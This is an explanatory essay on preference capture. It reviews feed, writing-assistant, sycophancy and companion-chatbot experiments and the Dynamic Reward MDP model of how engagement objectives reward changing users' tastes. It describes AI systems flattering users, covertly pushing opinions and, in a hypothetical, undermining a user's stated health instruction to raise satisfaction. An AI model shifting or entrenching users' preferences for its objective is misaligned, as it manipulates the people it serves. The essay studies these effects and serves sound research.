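# Why AI systems change what their users want: architecture, scale or design

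## What preference capture is, and what the three explanations claim

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each visitor to a site sees, usually by learning from past clicks. Suppose a news site runs one and judges it by click rate, the share of displayed stories that readers open. The software can raise that rate by predicting readers better, for example by showing more local politics and rugby to someone who follows both. It can also raise the rate by making readers easier to predict. If six months of crime stories lead a reader with varied interests to open nearly every crime story, the click rate rises, even though the software is no better at finding what that reader used to want.

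Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same two routes for a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. They call the second route "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning that an algorithm's output changes the data it later receives. In news recommendation they regard this as a form of cheating. It need not involve changing anyone's preferences, since a site can also make its audience easier to predict by driving away the readers it predicts badly. Nor does better prediction necessarily mean more clicks, because a predictable reader might predictably click on nothing. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, linked predictability to engagement in a simulation. They made artificial users choose less randomly in some regions of taste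 than in others, which let recommenders get more engagement there. A recommender trained for long-run engagement then concentrated the users' preferences in one spot. Because the researchers built the link into the simulation, it shows how the second route can increase engagement, but not how often it does so with real readers.

Chatbots also learn from people, mostly through ratings of their answers, so the same worry applies to them. People who share the worry disagree about the cause. Some think the effect is inherent in any system that learns from the people it influences. Others expect it to grow as models get larger, and still others trace it to particular choices of training signal and product. The cause matters because a developer can reverse a bad choice of reward in the next release, but the only way to avoid a property shared by every usable system of a kind is to do without that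 kind of system.

### Preference shift, preference capture and value capture

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces liking or disliking. Nobody can inspect such a process directly, so economists infer "revealed" preferences from choices and survey researchers ask people for "stated" ones. Both methods have known weaknesses, because a click depends on what the page offered and an answer depends on how the interviewer worded the question.

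A preference shift is any difference, good or bad, between a person's preferences after using a system and what they would have been without it. Someone who takes up birdwatching because of an app has undergone one. Preference capture is the narrower case in which an AI system lastingly changes or entrenches a person's preferences, in a direction that suits the system's objective and that the person did not choose on reflection. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities toward personal focus, but a shift that fades is not capture. If a news feed disgusts a reader with politics so much that he stops opening the site, that is not capture either, because the feed loses his clicks. If a woman asks an app to make her fond of running and it succeeds, it is not capture because she chose the change.

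"Preference capture" has no settled scholarly definition. *LAPPI* (2025), a paper on helping people set up optimization problems, uses the term in a harmless sense, for interactive tools that record what users want. The closest established idea is value capture. As the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines it in *Value Capture* (2024), a person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, enters a setting that offers a simplified and often numerical version of them, and lets that version, unmodified, dominate their reasoning. He tells of a couple on a European holiday who skipped the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. A better-documented case concerns American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education, but afterwards most wanted the highest-ranked school that would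 take them.

Value capture and preference capture overlap, but each includes cases the other excludes. Value capture requires neither AI nor a system that profits from the change. On Nguyen's account, a person who buys a step counter in order to get hooked on it can still suffer value capture, but the definition of preference capture excludes her if she thought it over first. Conversely, the reader whom a feed has trained to want crime stories has adopted no metric, so value capture does not cover her. The two also differ in what is lost. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not convey the full content of human values, so a person's rankings could stay the same while she loses some of the reasons behind them.

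In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as before but now apply them using a metric. For example, an academic may still say he cares about truth but judge each article by its citation count. This matters for measuring either effect, because a questionnaire about abstract values would not detect the change.

### Beliefs, preferences, entrenchment and agreement

Research on influence often conflates different effects, such as changing what people believe and changing what they want. Suppose Maya's town plans to replace a car park with a bus station, and a chatbot persuades her that the station will double her taxes. She now opposes it, but she wants the same things from her town as before. The chatbot has changed a belief, and a correct figure could undo the effect. Her preferences have changed if, after months of conversation and with every fact unchanged, she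 instead comes to care more about parking near the shops than about having buses.

Franklin and colleagues draw the same distinction between mental states that describe the world and those that aim to bring something about in it. Much of the literature blurs this distinction. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, concede that discussions of preference manipulation often concern beliefs as well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, combine preferences, beliefs and emotions in one "cognitive state". This simplifies the mathematics, but a proof about influence on this state may, in a given application, be about changing users' factual beliefs rather than their preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, avoid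 this confusion by giving beliefs and preferences separate variables, which are harder to estimate.

Entrenchment is easy to miss because the person's preferences don't appear to change. Suppose Maya rates her interest in celebrity news at 8 out of 10 in January, and without her feed's influence it would have fallen to 5 by December. The feed keeps showing her celebrity news, and in December her interest is still at 8. A before-and-after survey would show no change, even though her interest is three points higher than it would have been without the feed's influence. Carroll and colleagues call a version of this reward lock-in, a system's tendency to hold a person to the preferences they had when it learned what to aim for. In their example, developers fit a therapy chatbot to a client who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns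 when he might otherwise have begun to question them.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or give way to the user against the evidence. It belongs in a different category from all of these because it is behaviour of the model. If a chatbot endorses whatever Maya tells it about the bus station, she may be flattered into holding her view for years, or she may notice and stop asking. Only measuring how Maya responds can show which of these happens.

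### Baselines and reflective endorsement

People's opinions and tastes change even without AI systems, so a claim that a system influenced someone needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of inaction, comparing how a person's evaluations evolve with how they would have evolved if the system had done nothing. In their formal model of changing preferences, an objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that scores best on it makes those evaluations evolve differently from that baseline.

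Researchers can't observe the baseline for someone who did use the system, so they have to find a substitute. In the 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used the preferences that users would develop under a recommender that picks at random. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. Random stories also influence readers, and a reader without this site would probably use another one. A randomized experiment does better because its control group provides an average baseline, but the result still depends on what people in the control group do with their time.

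A baseline measures influence, but not whether the influence was welcome. People use tutors and therapists because they hope to turn out differently than they otherwise would. Ashton and Franklin distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A person can enjoy a film and wish they did not, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. Two readers may shift toward true crime by the same amount, with the same clicks, but one may be delighted and the other ashamed. Analyzing what the recommender did cannot distinguish these cases. Franklin and colleagues add preference-change preferences, which concern how preferences change. Someone may be content with a new taste but object to having acquired it through a technique that worked only because they were unaware of it.

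Reflective endorsement is weak evidence if the system has already had time to influence the person giving it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximize her later satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about health and supports her eating habits. Alice ends up satisfied, though the outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's final preferences, and on that test alone the assistant passes. Ashton and Franklin also point out that a recommender might change users' meta-preferences first and then respect them. Asking people beforehand helps, and so does asking them once they know how the change came about, but neither is decisive because people are often poor judges of tastes they have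 yet to acquire.

### How the systems learn

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict a very large body of text piece by piece, which produces a base model that can continue a passage in almost any voice. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that these comparisons serve as a proxy because nobody can write down precisely what people want from an answer.

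The reward is the score that training is designed to raise. For the assistant it is a predicted rating, and for the news recommender it might be a click. A click adds the same amount to the total whether the software served the reader well or changed what the reader wanted.

The optimization horizon is the number of future steps of reward that training takes into account. A recommender with a horizon of one step, which researchers call myopic, is rewarded only for a click on the story now on the screen. With a horizon of a hundred steps, it is also rewarded for clicks that today's story makes more likely next month, so a dull story that slowly builds a habit can be worth showing.

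### The explanations as claims about what would happen otherwise

We can test each explanation once we state what it predicts would happen if something were different. If capture is inherent in a class of systems, then every usable system in that class captures some users' preferences. A system in the class that did its job and captured nobody's preferences over a long enough period would refute the claim. The claim is limited to usable systems because a chatbot that never answers captures no one. Its defenders also have to define the class in advance, because otherwise they could redefine it to exclude any counterexample.

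The claim must also be about capture, not just preference shift. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure interaction are never neutral. If they are right, some preference shift is unavoidable, as it is with schoolteachers and newspapers. To show that capture is unavoidable, one must also show that the shifts last, that they run in the direction the objective favours, and that the people affected would not have chosen them.

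The scale explanation claims that the effect grows when size increases and everything else, including post-training, product and hours of use, stays the same. Size here means the computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that go into pre-training. Successive commercial models rarely meet that condition because their makers also change the training and features between releases, so more capture in a newer release would fit the design explanation just as well. If the effect stayed the same across a wide range of sizes, that would be evidence against the scale explanation, at least within that range. Growth in the number of users is a separate matter, since it can increase the number of people affected without changing the effect on any one of them.

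According to the design explanation, a developer can remove or reverse the effect by changing something feasible, such as the reward signal, the memory feature or the ranking rule, while keeping the same network at the same size. One successful change establishes this for the system in question, but a failed change does not rule it out, because an untried change might have worked. A successful change also refutes the claim that the effect is inherent to a class of systems, provided the altered system still belongs to that class. The scale explanation is compatible with either of the others, because an effect may grow with size whether it is inherent or a developer could remove it.

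### Three senses of "architecture"

People who claim that preference capture is inherent to AI systems often blame "the architecture", a term with at least three meanings. It can mean the structure of the neural network, the learning set-up (the objective and the algorithm that optimizes it), or the deployment loop, in which a system's outputs change the people who supply its later data. For example, a news recommender that retrains every night on its own readers' clicks is in such a loop, but a chatbot that was trained once on ratings from paid annotators and is never updated from its conversations with users is not, even if the two have the same network and algorithm.

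Krueger and colleagues describe a case where the learning set-up matters by itself. They added an outer loop to simulated recommenders, a selection process that runs around ordinary training and periodically replaces the worst-performing copies with copies of the best. Although the performance measure stayed the same, the recommenders with the outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger drift in the simulated users' interests. The network's structure did not cause this extra drift.

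By the definitions above, the learning set-up is also a design choice, since a developer can change it without changing the network. An effect can be inherent in one set-up and disappear in another, and people who agree on this may still disagree about whether to call the effect "architectural". Similarly, only part of what happens in a deployment loop comes from the algorithm. Kanwal and Tran separate the action that an algorithm selects from the interaction structure that designers and institutions set around it, such as how a product frames options or asks for input.

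### When two causes interact

Even with the terms defined, there may be no answer to whether architecture, scale or design is the cause. Suppose researchers test four versions of one assistant for a year and count how many of every 100 users show preference capture. The versions differ in model size and in whether the reward comes from outside experts checking accuracy or from users giving ratings on the spot. All the numbers are invented.

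| | Reward: outside check of accuracy | Reward: user's rating on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 | 2 |
| Large model | 1 | 12 |

The right-hand column supports the scale explanation, since a larger model raises the count from 2 to 12, and the bottom row supports the design explanation, since a different reward lowers it from 12 to 1. Both readings are correct, but there is no true percentage to assign to each factor. Size accounts for 10 extra cases and the reward for 11, a total of 21, while the mildest and worst versions differ by only 11. The inherence explanation could appeal only to the single case that remains in the left-hand column, and some third change that nobody tested might remove that one as well.

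An interaction like this has a plausible mechanism. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between a system having an incentive, meaning that some behaviour would raise its score, and the system pursuing it. They note that limited capacity can keep a system from pursuing an incentive. On-the-spot ratings might reward a small model for changing its users while the model is too weak to learn how. A large model under outside checks could learn how, but changing its users would not raise its score.

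A company that replaces its small, expert-checked assistant with a large one trained on user ratings will see the count go from 1 to 12. To find out which change mattered, it would also have to build and test a small assistant trained on user ratings and a large, expert-checked one.

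## What has been measured in people

The debate over what causes preference capture depends partly on how much of it occurs. The best evidence comes from randomized experiments, which randomly assign people to different versions of a feed, a writing assistant or a chatbot. The groups start out alike on average, so a clear difference between them afterwards is probably due to the version they used. However, few of these experiments asked people what they wanted. Most recorded how people behaved on a site, what they thought about politics, how they felt about a party, or what they intended to do next.

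Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve and a treatment raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, about 58% of the treated group will score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. For an increase of 0.03 standard deviations, the figure is about 51%.

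### Experiments on social media feeds

Facebook and Instagram use algorithms to choose and order the posts each user sees. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election that gave some users a chronological feed instead, with the newest posts first. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023) puts the sample at about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They looked at both people's positions on issues and affective polarization, meaning hostility toward the opposing party.

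Behaviour changed a good deal over the three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer posts with insults or slurs. But Guess and colleagues detected no significant change in either kind of polarization, in political knowledge or in other key attitudes. Their sample was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. Two related experiments, one that cut back posts from like-minded sources and one that removed reshared posts, did not change political attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

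The chronological feed changed several things, so its effects may have partly cancelled out. Seeing fewer insults might make someone warmer toward the other party, while seeing more untrustworthy political posts makes them colder. The participants were already used to the algorithm, so the experiment measured the effect of removing it, which may differ from the effect of first encountering it.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching X's algorithmic feed on and off. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Within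 this group, switching to the algorithmic feed made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with staying on the chronological feed. Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed these opinions by only about 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

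Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began following those accounts, so they would keep seeing the posts even in a chronological feed. To check this, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people the experiment had moved to the algorithm than for people who had stayed off it.

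If this explanation is right, an algorithm can have a lasting effect on someone's opinions through the accounts she follows, and her opinions might drift back if she unfollowed them. The evidence that the effect persists is also indirect. The researchers compared two groups that had chosen different feeds before the experiment began, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the groups may explain some of the asymmetry.

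One of their outcomes, how participants ranked policy areas by priority, comes close to a preference. Those who had moved to the algorithm gave 0.11 standard deviations more weight to subjects that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. But someone who reads many posts about crime may come to believe that there is more of it, and so rank it higher without caring more about safety.

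A third set of researchers moved or added only particular posts in the feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as opposition to cooperation between the parties. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving the worst-scoring posts down in some people's feeds and adding more of them to others'.

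Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization, but that rise has been slow, and two degrees is a small change on a 100-degree scale. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure how long the difference lasted.

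These are feelings about other people, not preferences about what to read, and it is not clear that the changes benefited the feed. Preference capture requires a change that suits the system's objective, which for a social media feed is largely engagement. On X, the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to it, but more entertaining posts could explain that increase without the shift in opinion. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people's feelings changed, but the researchers detected no effect on visits, reposts, likes or time spent.

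None of these experiments retrained a ranking algorithm to pursue a different goal, such as showing people what they say they want to see, so they do not establish whether the pursuit of engagement caused the changes. Replacing an engagement-driven feed with a chronological one changes the objective, but it also removes personalization and stops adding posts from strangers.

### Polarized networks without a recommendation algorithm

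Some of what people blame on feed algorithms may come from social media itself. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a simple artificial platform whose users were language models, each with a persona and the ability to post, repost and follow others. No recommendation algorithm tailored their feeds, but the users still sorted themselves into echo chambers by following others like themselves. A small elite got most of the attention, and the politically extreme had disproportionate influence.

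If human networks form the same way, removing the algorithm from a platform would leave much of the polarization in place, which fits the Facebook result. However, the simulation measured who followed whom, and a network can divide without anyone's preferences changing. Football players who all sit together in the school canteen by the end of the first week, for example, have sorted themselves by tastes they already had. An algorithm that speeds up this sorting changes what people see and may change what they later want, but the sorting alone is not preference capture.

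Simulated users also may not behave like people. Language models learn from text that includes posts from real platforms, most of which used ranking algorithms at the time. A model playing a conservative or a liberal may imitate habits that those algorithms encouraged, so leaving the algorithm out of the simulation doesn't fully remove its influence. A short persona may produce a caricature whose politics are more consistent than a real person's. And a simulated user has no family, job or other source of news to pull it away from the platform.

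Simulations are easier to defend as a way of choosing what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulates several possible changes to a feed to compare them before any human trial. It cites the expense of real experiments, which require either a custom browser extension and willing users or the cooperation of a platform, and platforms increasingly restrict access.

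### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A feed influences people through what they read, whereas a writing assistant supplies words that people adopt as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two saw suggested continuations from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. The task took about six minutes on average.

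Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestions, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model, so they were not just accepting what it suggested.

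In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted it by 0.19 in the opposite direction. Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

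Jakesch and colleagues measured a shift in opinion, minutes after the treatment. Whether someone thinks social media is good for society depends on what they believe its effects are and which effects they think matter, so a new fact could have changed their answer. The researchers doubt that new arguments explain the whole shift, partly because the assistant influenced people's writing from the first sentence, whereas they would expect persuasion to happen gradually. They suggest that people may also infer what they believe from what they have just written.

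Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they had thought before the task. They asked only afterwards, because people who state a view beforehand may feel committed to it. The answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used, although random assignment should have made their real earlier opinions similar across the groups. Some participants apparently misremembered their earlier views. Surveys that ask people what they used to want could underestimate preference capture for the same reason.

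*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the effect is not limited to opinions about social media. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and that suggestions during writing moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. This difference fits the idea that writing something helps make people believe it.

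In all these experiments, the researchers chose the opinion and told the model to push it. The experiments show that an assistant can shift its user's views. How often commercial assistants do so depends on whether they lean consistently to one side, which the experiments did not measure.

### Sycophantic chatbots

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever the user already thinks, so it has no fixed opinion to push. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common this is. They gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these posts.

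They then ran two experiments on people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or sided with the forum's readers. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or not.

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflict rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and as less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts, at about two points and one and a half points respectively. Real conflicts are probably the better guide, since people have something at stake in them and know more about them than any chatbot does.

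Cheng and colleagues measured judgments and intentions right after the conversation but did not check whether anyone later apologized. As with Maya and the bus station, the chatbot may have changed what people believed about the quarrel without changing what they wanted from the relationship. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which suggests that some participants may have had fewer reasons to weigh.

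The experiments also had no control group that thought the conflict over alone, because both groups received advice from a chatbot. Some of the one-point difference may therefore come from the non-sycophantic chatbot talking people out of a view they would otherwise have kept. The experiments measure the difference between two kinds of advice, not how far sycophancy moved people from the views they would have reached without AI.

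The participants also said they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more likely to return to it, and they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings would be rewarding the behaviour that made users less willing to reconcile. This training would encourage flattery, but it would become preference capture only if the flattery lastingly changed what users wanted.

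### Companion chatbots and the desire for more

The closest thing to a measurement of changed wants comes from an experiment on chatbots designed to befriend their users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one language model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version told jokes, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if it cared about the relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned each participant a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

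The researchers measured separately how much people liked the chatbot and how much they wanted to keep using it. The two usually go together, but in addiction wanting can continue without liking, as when a gambler who no longer enjoys the casino still feels driven to go. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because participants liked the warm versions less and the cold ones more than they had at first.

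Signs of wanting moved in the opposite direction. People were on average 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this gap grew over the month. By the end, those who had talked to a warm version also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points after adjusting for their answers before the experiment. Discussing personal matters instead of politics increased that intention by 7.5 points. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm version, and the warmest put some people off. Giving the model access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference.

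An intention to seek AI companionship is at least partly a preference, and random assignment provides a comparison group, so this is reasonable evidence of a preference shift. It is less clear whether the shift was capture. The final survey came at the end of the month of daily conversations, so it could not show whether the desire would last once people stopped. Much of the growth in sadness occurred in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, and some of it may have been ordinary regret at finishing something. The researchers also did not report whether people would, on reflection, have approved of wanting more AI companionship. A month of conversations with warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with cold ones, which makes it harder to argue that the new desire served participants well, although people reasonably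 want many things that don't improve their scores on a health questionnaire.

A new desire for AI companionship would benefit a company that profits from frequent conversations. The model in the experiment had no objective to encourage that desire, because the researchers set its warmth by hand. Kirk and colleagues also present evidence that commercial models have become warmer. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little less warm than the version of the experimental model that had the strongest effects. They suggest that companies may have caused the increase by training on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

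### What the null results rule out

If the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had been making the average user noticeably more hostile to the other party, in a way that a chronological feed would undo within three months, Guess and colleagues would very probably have detected it in their experiments. Anyone who still blames the algorithm for a large effect has to explain why switching to a chronological feed didn't remove it. One possible answer is that the algorithm had already caused the effect, and people's habits or the accounts they followed kept it in place. The results from X give this answer some support, but only for opinions on current issues and on a different platform. A better test would give an algorithmic feed to people who have never used one.

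These studies mainly asked about politics, so the results rule out much less about preferences. A Facebook user who had come to want celebrity gossip every morning, and wished she hadn't, would have given the same answers about the two parties as before.

Slow changes are also hard to detect. Suppose a feed moves people by 0.02 standard deviations every three months, too little for even the Facebook experiment to detect. If every quarter added the same amount, the total after ten years would be 0.8 standard deviations, enough to put 79% of users above the average for people who had never used the feed. But the effects may not add up like this. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, multiplying the first week's effect by the number of weeks would have given the wrong result for three outcomes. Warm chatbots made people see the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool within a week, and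 that perception then stayed level. The extra appeal of the warm versions shrank, while sadness at parting grew.

Kirk and colleagues also gave a separate group of 1,506 people one conversation and surveyed them a month later. By then, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on their intention to seek AI companionship, although four weeks of daily conversations had produced one. This suggests that single-session experiments can miss effects that build up with use. However, the daily users had talked to the chatbot throughout the month, while the others had last used it a month earlier, so part of the difference may come from how recently people had used it. Surveying the daily users some months after they stopped would help separate the effect of repeated use from that of recent use.

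Experiments that change one person's feed also leave everyone else's alone. A participant whose feed becomes calmer still has friends who repeat what they read in theirs. If politicians and newspapers have learned from feeds to write angrier headlines, the treatment and control groups both read those headlines, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole towns or circles of friends and compare them with others. The null results are therefore evidence only about how much a person's feed affects that person while their surroundings stay the same, and the combined effect on a society could be larger.

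Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a feed moved 2 people in every 100 by a full standard deviation and nobody else, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. On a platform with a hundred million users, that 2% would be two million people. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences in effect between the types of people they had specified in advance. On X, the shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

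Kirk and colleagues sorted individual participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over the month. They classed 23% as showing signs of dependency because these people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That percentage means little by itself, since random changes in ratings would put some people in this group even if the chatbot had no effect. The comparison between versions is more informative, with about 4 more people in every 100 falling into the group with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. Among people who talked to a warm chatbot about personal matters, which is how people use companion apps, the excess was about 9 in every 100.

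## The case that capture is built into systems that learn from the people they influence

Unlike the model in the companion chatbot experiment, many commercial systems train on rewards that come from their users. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, starts from this fact in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to make the most general argument for expecting capture. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021) quotes the central passage, which is about social media algorithms that aim to maximize the chance that users click on what they are shown. Russell argues that making users more predictable achieves this better than finding items they already like, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

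Predictability alone does not guarantee clicks, so later versions of the argument hold that a system can benefit from making users easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues framed their 2022 simulation this way. Suppose a film service trains its software to maximize the stars that viewers give, and Priya gives four stars only to slow family dramas, of which the service has few. The software could search harder for dramas she would like, or it could show her thrillers for a year, until she gives four stars to almost any thriller. The second method brings in more stars because the service has thousands of thrillers.

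For this to work, Priya's ratings must depend on her tastes when she gives them, the service's choices must be able to change those tastes, and some of the tastes it could lead her to must result in her giving more stars than she does now. If so, a training method that reliably finds the highest-scoring behaviour will find behaviour that changes her tastes. The software needs enough data on which sequences of films led to more stars, but it doesn't need a theory of Priya's mind.

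### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in their 2024 paper, with Russell as a co-author. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that acts step by step and collects a reward at each step. It has a single, fixed reward function. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, lets the reward function change along with the person. It has five parts:

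- **S** is the set of possible states of the outside world, such as which films Priya has already seen.
- **Θ** (the Greek letter theta) is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A single cognitive state is θ.
- **A** is the set of actions open to the system, such as the films it can recommend. The paper's definition of influence also requires one of these actions to be doing nothing.
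- **T** is the rule for what happens next. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, if they are now in s and θ and the system takes action a.
- **Rθ** is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score she would give to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

T represents influence, since the person's next cognitive state can depend on what the system does. Under Rθ, the same person can score the same action differently at different times. Anyone training a system must first decide which of these scores counts at each step, because the model doesn't specify it.

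Carroll and colleagues argue that developers must choose which of a person's evaluations to count, even if they use a single reward function that treats the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world. If the function always uses the person's current evaluation, the developer has chosen to count only current preferences, and that choice needs a defence. If the function could use some other evaluation, the developer still has to choose one.

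### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step turns him back. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see them, even if he became a believer, and he scores each showing at -100. As a believer, he always wants to see them, even if he stopped believing, and he scores each showing at +100. No rule for choosing the system's actions is best by both standards.

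Suppose the developer counts the score Bob gives each action at the moment it happens. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. They argue that recommender systems trained for long-run engagement implicitly use it, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The first showing then scores -100, because Bob is still in his natural state, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, influencing Bob at every step scores -100 + 100(H - 1), or 100(H - 2).

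If doing nothing earns 0, influence wins once H exceeds 2. A mathematically identical example in the paper gives doing nothing a score of 10 per step in the person's original state, but the result is the same:

| Number of steps (H) | Constant influence | Doing nothing, at 0 per step | Doing nothing, at 10 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 | 100 |

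A critic might object that the scores were chosen to favor influence. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first showing at -10,000, and influencing him would then take a long time to produce a higher total than leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues answer that if the natural Bob may raise his objection to outweigh the believer's approval, the believer may raise his approval in turn, and so on without end. Adding up the scores assumes that a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other, which philosophers dispute.

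Another of their examples shows how much depends on this assumption. A person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After the system changes her, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, but she gives both options higher scores after the change. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points, while influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the last earns 185. The highest-scoring policy therefore spends nine of the ten steps influencing her, which she opposes in both states.

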